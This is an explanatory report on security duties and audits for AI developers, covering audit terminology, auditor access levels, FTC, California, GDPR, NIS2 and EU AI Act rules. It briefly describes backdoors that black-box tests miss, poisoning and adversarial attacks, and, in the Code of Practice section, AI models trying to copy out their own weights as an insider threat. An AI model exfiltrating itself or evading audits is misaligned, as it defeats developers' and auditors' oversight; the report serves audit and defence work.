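# Security duties and audits for AI developers, and how machine-learning models are audited

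## What it means to audit an AI developer or a model

In an audit, an independent party examines evidence, judges it against criteria stated in advance, and reports a conclusion. Companies have long bought audits of their accounts, and many now buy audits of their computer security. In the AI industry, an auditor may examine a developer, including its staff, computers and procedures, or just one of the developer's machine-learning models.

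AI developers have security duties under general cybersecurity and privacy law, and several governments have added rules written for AI. The largest developers have also made voluntary commitments. Few of these laws and commitments require a developer to let an outsider audit it, though an Illinois mandate is one exception. Model auditing is also new. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that third parties rigorously check the leading developers, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, though they counted some early pilots as audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels.

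Outside audits of the largest American developers are about to become more common. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation focused on independent audits and internal controls. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but the objection is fair because an audit depends on those details.

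### The parts of an audit

The accounting profession has settled most of the vocabulary. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five elements of any assurance engagement: three separate parties, a subject that somebody can measure or judge, suitable criteria for judging it, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written report. ICAEW's *The five elements* identifies the three parties as the practitioner who does the work, the party responsible for the information, and the users who will rely on the report, at least one of whom must be somebody other than the responsible party. The criteria help make judgements consistent. Without them, two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

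In the yearly audit of an American listed company, for example, the auditor's report must follow *AS 3101*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees such auditors. The criteria come from the financial reporting framework that the company uses. The auditor examines evidence for the figures "on a test basis", which means checking a sample rather than every transaction. The auditor must be a registered accounting firm, independent of the company under federal securities law, and must state the year it began serving that client. A clean conclusion is an opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. The firm must address the report to the company's shareholders and board.

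Even a clean opinion is limited, because the auditor plans the work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. Sample wording from the accounting firm BerryDunn (2021) describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

A SOC 2 examination is the nearest common equivalent in security. To reassure its customers, who are the report's main readers, a software company hires an accounting firm to test its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The evidence might include lists of who can log in to which system, or records of who approved a change. The firm then gives an opinion on the company's description of its controls and on their design. The fuller version also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

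The criteria are the weakest part of an AI safety audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a developer claims only to have thought about safety before a release, confirming the claim is worth little. They want auditors to assess developers against the law and good industry practice as well as the developers' own statements. Being a separate organisation is also not enough to make an auditor independent. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from two international standards bodies, defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A firm that reviews controls it helped to design, an example Desai gives, might be independent but not impartial.

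### Audit, evaluation, certification, attestation, inspection

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that they may lose their meaning as a result.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. Red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, is one way to run such a test. The resulting measurement becomes part of an audit when an independent party compares it with a criterion and reports the result. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and discuss it alongside verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true.

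ISO/IEC defines attestation as issuing a statement that given requirements have been shown to be met. The statement is a declaration if a company issues it about itself, and a certification if a third party issues it, as when a certifying body states that a company's management system or product meets a published standard. In accreditation, another body vouches for the certifier's competence. Accountants instead use "attestation" for a formal opinion on a company's description of its controls, so a SOC 2 report is an attestation report and not a certificate, though marketing material sometimes confuses the two.

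Sources disagree more about how "conformity assessment" relates to auditing. In EU law, conformity assessment is the procedure a provider uses to show, alone or through an outside body, that a product meets EU requirements. ISO/IEC treat auditing as one activity within conformity assessment, whereas the US government's definitions in NTIA's *Glossary of terms* treat audit as the broader term. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining technology and process together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

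Internal and external audits differ in who controls the auditor. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the organisation under review performs it, second-party when a customer or another body with a user's interest does, and third-party when the checker is independent and has no such interest. An outside consultant who works under the company's control still performs a first-party check. Second-party and third-party audits both count as external, but their findings may stay private. For example, ICAEW accepts an engagement in which an outside firm examines management's operations and reports to the company's own board, which decides whether to publish the report.

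In a government inspection, an inspector has the legal power to demand documents or entry without the company's consent, and a regulator can follow up with orders or fines. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are also public bodies, but the tests they run before a model's release are evaluations done with the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems which developers then addressed before release.

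### Four things to secure

A developer trains a model by running a program that feeds it large quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The weights make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, inside the company or for customers. Customers usually reach it through an API, an interface that takes their inputs and returns outputs without giving them the weights. The developer also adds filters, standing instructions and monitoring for abuse around the model.

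"Security" can therefore refer to at least four things. The most familiar is protecting the company's networks and its users' data. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug.

A model's weights need their own protection. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. The leak didn't require a break-in at Meta because outsiders already had the files.

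An audit can also examine how well the model resists manipulation and misuse. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal did this through access to the product, without needing stolen weights or a flaw in Anthropic's own network.

Governance, the fourth, covers the decisions and responsibilities that keep the rest in order. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, according to a TechCrunch story that Brundage and colleagues cite. OpenAI said the model was not a frontier model and needed no separate report. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the company had committed to do, and an auditor would need that criterion in writing before reaching a finding.

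A developer can do well on one of the four and badly on another. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public API has sound log-in checks, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while its weight storage and training computers are comparatively exposed. An auditor who tested only the API would give an accurate and favourable report, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the API's protections. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

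The same paper describes three more ways that a correct finding about one part can mislead about the whole. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product but not a riskier internal model. The developer may change a filter, or give the model a new tool, after the test. And a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that chains many of its actions together. The paper concludes that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. That seems right for any claim about a developer's overall risk, though it makes the audit longer and more expensive, and a narrow audit is still useful to readers who know its scope.

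### How much the auditor sees

What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish these grades:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-made attacks, automated attacks that need no internal information |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | The above, plus attacks guided by that information |
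| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any process on the model, but not to copy its weights | The above, plus attacks that use the model's internals, study of its internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning (further training) |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, weights included | The same tests, plus the ability to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results | Review of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

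The last row is a separate kind of access that can accompany any of the others. Usage varies slightly, and Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. The access in the third row allows every model test that full white-box access allows, so a developer's fear of losing its weights is a reason to control how auditors work, but a poor reason to confine them to the model's outputs.

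Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for any audit, because querying a model is easy to repeat, works whatever the model's internal design, and yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets can miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters a great deal if somebody might steal the weights.

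The two positions are compatible because one concerns the minimum access an auditor should accept and the other concerns the access a thorough audit needs. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had only the minimum, black-box access through an API, while a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes had tested deeper access.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

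It takes more than one kind of evidence to show whether a duty exists, whether anyone checks it, and whether the check would find a fault. A statute proves that a duty exists, who it applies to and when it takes effect, but not that anyone complies.

A certificate or attestation report proves that an outsider examined certain controls against certain criteria, on a date or over a period. It does not prove that a model is safe, and it provides no evidence about matters outside its scope. Desai worries that customers will mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

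In an evaluation, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a hundred failed attacks show only that these testers, with the access and time they had, did not find one. Failed attacks are stronger evidence when the testers were skilled and saw the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

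Reports of outside assessments at leading AI companies can show what assessors did and found. They are a poor guide to how often assessments find nothing, or to what went unpublished, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

The most direct way to test an audit method is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, and finding it does not show how many faults exist in models already on the market. Field studies of older audit mandates, such as those in finance or pollution control, provide evidence about incentives by recording how auditors behave when the company under audit chooses and pays them. These studies do not show whether an honest auditor would be technically able to find a fault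 in a model.

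## General security and privacy law that already reaches AI developers

A company that runs a chatbot holds its users' names, payment details and conversations, so it has security duties even if no law mentions AI. Most of these duties require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and a regulator decides, usually after a breach, whether the company provided it. From January 2027, California also requires many businesses to undergo a cybersecurity audit every year, although a company's own employee may carry it out.

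### The Federal Trade Commission's security orders

The United States has no general federal statute on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, fills much of the gap with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Poor security is deceptive when a company promises protection it does not provide and the promise would matter to a reasonable customer. It is unfair when it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC may apply the unfairness test to security.

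Section 5 has no revenue or data threshold, so it covers almost any for-profit AI developer with American customers. Nobody checks compliance in advance, and FTC staff usually investigate after a breach, a complaint or a news report. In July 2023, for example, The Washington Post published a demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. It included questions about a bug that had exposed the titles of ChatGPT users' conversations that March.

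Most security cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without requiring it to admit fault. The order adds checks that the statute lacks. The company must run a written security programme, and a senior manager must certify compliance every year. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can reject, examines the programme soon after the order and then every two years, for twenty years in many orders. The FTC receives the initial assessment and can demand the later ones.

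These orders became more specific after 2018, when another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. The court held that an order simply to have reasonable security was too vague to enforce. Newer orders name particular safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, and limit how much the assessor may rely on managers' assurances.

Two FTC cases involve companies whose business is close to an AI developer's. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring GoDaddy, which hosts websites for small businesses, to hire an independent assessor. The FTC had alleged that GoDaddy advertised good security while lacking basic safeguards. In 2023 the doorbell-camera company Ring settled charges that it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had trained algorithms on videos without consent. Ring paid $5.8 million for refunds and had to delete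 models and algorithms derived from videos it had wrongly reviewed. Losing a model might cost an AI developer much more than a fine of that size.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Once the company is under an order, it can be fined up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order, although its outside assessor had issued favourable reports in the years between.

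### California's yearly cybersecurity audit

An FTC order binds one company, normally after something has gone wrong, whereas California's cybersecurity audit rule applies a similar check to a whole class of businesses beforehand. The California Privacy Protection Agency listed the FTC's order against the hotel company Marriott among the documents it relied on. The state's voters had called for such a rule in a 2020 ballot measure. IAPP's *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining reasonable cybersecurity*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, treats the rule as the agency's definition of the "reasonable" security that state law already required. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

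A business needs an audit if, in the previous calendar year, it earned at least half its revenue from selling or sharing consumers' personal information. It also needs one if it had gross revenue above $26,625,000 (the figure given by Workplace Privacy Report) and handled the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers. The state adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation every two years, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

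The first deadline depends on revenue. The dates below come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026) explains which year's revenue counts.

| Annual gross revenue | Period the first audit covers | Report and certification due |
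|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million in 2026 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million in 2028 | 1 January 2029 to 1 January 2030 | 1 April 2030 |

After that, a business that meets the criteria on 1 January of any year must have an audit covering the next twelve months. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that larger businesses can better afford to go first, while smaller ones can benefit from what the profession learns in the meantime.

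The auditor must assess how well the security programme protects personal information, and whether the programme suits the company's size and the data it handles. The auditor examines both the written policy and how the company carries it out and enforces it. The regulation lists eighteen components, including log-in protection, encryption, limits on who can reach which data, penetration testing (in which hired testers try to break in), network monitoring, secure coding, oversight of suppliers, and plans for responding to an incident. The auditor assesses only those that apply to the company's systems, so no single control is mandatory for every company, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out.

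The written report must identify the criteria and the specific evidence, such as documents, tests and interviews, and explain why they justify the findings. It must also describe weaknesses that raise the risk to personal information and the company's plan and timetable for fixing them. The auditor may not base the findings primarily on management's statements. According to National Law Review's *California’s CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* (2026), the company and the auditor must keep the relevant documents for at least five years.

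The auditor may be an employee but must be qualified, objective and independent. An auditor who helped write the company's security procedures, or who maintains its defences, may not assess that work. If the company uses internal auditors, the most senior one must report to an executive with no direct responsibility for cybersecurity. That executive must conduct any performance review and set the auditor's pay. The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft gave these tasks to the board of directors, but the agency moved them to management after businesses objected.

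The change weakens the audit. An internal auditor still works for the company, however carefully it arranges the reporting lines. The executive who sets the auditor's pay may have reasons to prefer a favourable report, such as a pending sale of the company. But an experienced employee may know where the weak systems are, and the regulation gives the auditor a right to the relevant information.

Each year the agency receives a certification from an executive, who declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that the business has not tried to influence the auditor. The certification mainly shows that an audit took place. The agency does not automatically receive the audit report, so it would have to ask for it to learn what the auditor found. Data Protection Report expects the agency to build an active Audits Division under its recently appointed Chief Privacy Auditor.

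California's privacy law allows fines of up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 per intentional violation, at the rates set in 2025. No audit deadline has passed yet, so the best guide to enforcement is the privacy agency's other work. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, and hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress.

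A company that already has a SOC 2 report or an ISO security certificate can reuse that work, but it must also meet any requirements the work doesn't cover. The agency refused to treat following a well-known security framework as compliance in itself, because a company can follow a framework without being audited.

### Europe: GDPR Article 32 and NIS2

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Its examples of security measures include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of whether the safeguards work. It does not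 require an outsider to do the testing.

National data protection authorities enforce the duty. They can order a company to hand over information and can carry out data protection audits, though many cases begin with a complaint or a breach. A company must normally report a breach to its authority within 72 hours of learning of it. The maximum fine for violating Article 32 is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the authority also finds a violation of the GDPR's basic principles, which include keeping data secure, the maximum rises to €20 million or 4 per cent.

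In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency in which thieves took the personal data of millions of people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself show that safeguards were inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove they were appropriate. It added that an expert's report is not always necessary to prove this, and not always sufficient. A recent audit would therefore help a developer defend itself, but might not be enough.

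NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, protects important services whether or not they hold personal data. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. It applies mainly to organisations in listed sectors that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

NIS2 covers an AI developer only through its other activities, because AI development is not one of the listed sectors. The list includes cloud computing, data centres, managed IT services for businesses, search engines and social networks. A company that rents out computing power for training models is therefore covered if it is large enough. A developer that serves its own models through an API probably is too, because the directive defines cloud computing as on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble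 includes software delivered as a service. The case is weaker for a company that only trains a model and publishes the weights, but if it is established in the EU, it might count as a research organisation, a category that covers applied research for commercial use.

Covered organisations must manage risks to the systems they use for their operations and services, including risks from suppliers. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A 2024 implementing regulation also requires cloud providers and several other digital businesses to have their security independently reviewed. Employees may conduct the review if they are outside the line of authority of the staff under review. California has a similar arrangement.

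The authorities can inspect "essential" entities, which include large cloud providers, without waiting for an incident, and can subject them to regular security audits by an independent body or by the authority itself. "Important" entities, such as medium-sized cloud providers and all search engines, normally face checks only after evidence of a problem. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4 per cent for important ones.

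### Duties that arrive through customers

Some duties fall on the developer's customers, who pass them on by contract. Under the GDPR, when a developer handles personal data for a business customer, their contract must let the customer, or an auditor the customer chooses, audit and inspect the developer. Many business customers accept an existing audit report instead of sending their own auditor.

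American banks have also passed model checks on to their suppliers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. It asked banks to have each model validated by people who generally had not built or used it and had no stake in its approval. Banks applied this to models they bought as well as their own, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks' service providers also relied on the guidance.

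On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay.

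For a model of that kind, validation has three parts. The validators examine the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data. They compare the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. They also keep monitoring the model, because a change in customers or the economy can make a sound model inaccurate. The bank should validate a vendor's model even when the vendor will not reveal the code or data. It may use its own staff or outsiders for this work.

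The new guidance puts less emphasis on independence than the old guidance did. It still calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made, but it also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. Supervisors cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. In practice, a vendor whose model fails validation loses the sale.

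A chatbot supplier is therefore outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve expects each bank to choose suitable controls for such tools through its ordinary risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out the hardest problems alone. In April 2026 the agencies were planning to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

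Separate federal security guidelines still apply to the chatbot supplier if it handles bank customers' information. They direct banks to require appropriate safeguards in their contracts with service providers and, where the risk justifies it, to review audits or test results. A supplier may therefore face questions about its data security even though no supervisor's guidance sets out how to validate its model.

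### One company, duty by duty

Suppose an American company earned $200 million in 2026 from a chatbot with two million users in California. It also sells subscriptions in the EU, offers its model to European businesses through an API, and supplies a customer-service chatbot to a large American bank.

| Source of the duty | Why it applies | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | It sells to American consumers | The FTC, usually after a complaint or breach | A consent order, then fines for breaking it |
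| California audit regulation | Revenue and user numbers both exceed the thresholds | An internal or external auditor, every year | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |
| GDPR Article 32 | It offers a service to people in the EU | Data protection authorities; business customers under contract | Up to €10 million |
| NIS2 | Its API probably counts as cloud computing | National cybersecurity authorities, with or without an incident | A maximum of at least €10 million |
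| Bank's contract | It handles the bank's customer information | The bank | Loss of the contract |

Two per cent of the company's revenue is $4 million, so the maximum fine under Article 32 is the fixed €10 million. California's total is harder to predict because the law sets a fine per violation, and a missed audit might count as one violation or many.

The California audit has the nearest deadline. The company's first audit covers all of 2027, and it must finish the report and certify the audit by 1 April 2028. If it had earned $90 million in both 2026 and 2027, it would have had another year. It should choose its auditor early, because one who starts in 2028 would have to reconstruct evidence from the previous year. If the auditor is an employee, that person cannot report to the head of security.

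Now suppose the company protects its customer database well but lets dozens of engineers copy the model's weights to their laptops. The FTC would struggle to show that this injured consumers, unless the company had advertised better protection. A California auditor might never look at the weights, because the audit concerns personal information and the eighteen components do not mention them. Arguably the audit should cover them, because a 2025 amendment extended the law's definition of personal information to AI systems that can output it. European data protection authorities similarly hold that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Both arguments depend on what the particular model can reveal.

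NIS2 is the most likely of these laws to cover the problem, because it applies to the systems a company uses to provide its service, whatever they contain. Even then, an authority would have to accept that the API is a cloud service, and its auditor would have to think to check the laptops.

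## European duties for AI systems and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closer to covering the copied weights in that example, because it makes securing the most capable models a separate duty. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems with risky uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and another for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under both, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

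### Article 15 and the attacks it names

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot normally falls outside both groups, but a software firm that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

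Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as it is in use. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that was measured. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for instance through a backup. If the system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit the risk that the system learns from its own biased outputs.

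For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Article 15 names several attacks that ordinary IT security may miss:

- In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by slipping mislabelled scans into the set from which a diagnostic system learns.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model that the provider downloads and builds on.
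- Adversarial inputs exploit a finished system's mistakes. Researchers have printed patterns on spectacle frames that made face-recognition software identify the wearer as somebody else.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information. By querying a model repeatedly, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

The provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks "where appropriate". The article does not specify a test or a pass mark, so an assessor has no precise criteria unless a technical standard supplies them.

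### When a provider may assess itself

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone in seven of the eight Annex III areas. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to see the work beforehand, although national authorities can demand the documents and data later.

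Biometric systems, such as face recognition, have a stricter rule. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the European Commission's request, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task. (If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

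The notified body conducts a full audit, examining the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, which goes well beyond black-box access. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, and it returns for periodic audits.

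For AI in regulated products, the Act adds its requirements to the checks those products already undergo. A notified body examining a medical device will have to consider Article 15 as well as clinical safety.

Whether a firm can assess its own system depends more on what the system is used for than on how hard it is to secure. A firm that sells a CV-ranking tool assesses itself even if it has applied no standard, although an attacker could poison its training data as easily as a face-recognition company's.

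### Later dates, late standards and the Cyber Resilience Act

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

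One reason for the delay was the lack of standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them, including one on cybersecurity for Article 15. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The two bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was on quality management.

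Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's original proposal made the new high-risk dates depend on whether standards and assessment bodies were ready. The adopted dates are fixed, so the duties could take effect before the standards are ready. In that case, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body to assess it, unless the Commission had issued its own specifications. The other Annex III providers would have to judge for themselves what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is.

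The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law from 2024, may settle part of that question. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including remote processing that a product needs to work. A downloadable chatbot app is therefore probably covered, whereas a model that customers reach only through an API generally falls under NIS2 instead. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III date. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours.

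If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness. The AI Act's assessment procedure generally applies, so a company that may assess itself under Article 43 can assess its compliance with both laws at once. However, products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical" must have their cybersecurity assessed under that law's own procedure. For some of them, such as firewalls, this means assessment by an outside body or an EU cybersecurity certificate.

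### Article 55 and the most capable models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then, such as GPT-4.1. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate other models.

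The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Act's preamble, this protection should address accidental leaks, theft and unauthorised access, for example by securing the weights and controlling physical access to servers.

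Article 55 does not require an outsider to do or check any of this. The preamble mentions independent external testing, but only "as appropriate".

### The Code of Practice: attackers and insiders

The article's wording is too general for an engineer to build from. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns it into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were among the independent experts who chaired the drafting, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

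Signing the Code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists, following it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 55, though it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that non-signatories should expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

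Under the security commitment, each signatory defines a Security Goal that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least two groups. "Non-state external threats" are attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the target. "Insider threats" include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired, as well as AI models that try to copy out their own weights.

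The Code does not name foreign intelligence services. A signatory must add "other expected threat actors" based on its models' current and expected capabilities. It would be hard to argue that a leading developer should not expect state hackers, but the company makes that judgement itself. If it sets its goal too low, an auditor who checks its defences only against that stated goal could still give it a favourable report.

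Under the detailed measures, a signatory keeps a secure register of every location and device, such as a laptop, that holds unreleased weights, and sets up alerts for when weights are copied to devices it does not manage. It encrypts stored weights, limits the number of people with access, and checks those permissions at least every six months. It guards against insiders by running background checks on staff who could reach the weights, training employees to recognise and report threats, and periodically testing staff integrity. It also runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and checks training data for signs of tampering.

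A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that the duty to secure a model can end when a competitor publishes the weights of a better one.

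To verify these measures, the Code calls for regular independent external security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". Leading developers employ large security teams and can plausibly say that their internal expertise is adequate. The Code also calls for frequent red teaming of network and physical access, which a company's own staff may carry out, and for bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws in public-facing systems. A signatory could therefore follow the security commitment for years without an outside review of how it protects its model weights.

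### External model evaluations and their two exemptions

The Code is stricter about testing the models themselves. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have outside evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience evaluating models, and they must be independent of the company financially, operationally and in their management.

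The company must give external evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation. The company then includes any available external reports in its Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It sends this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model.

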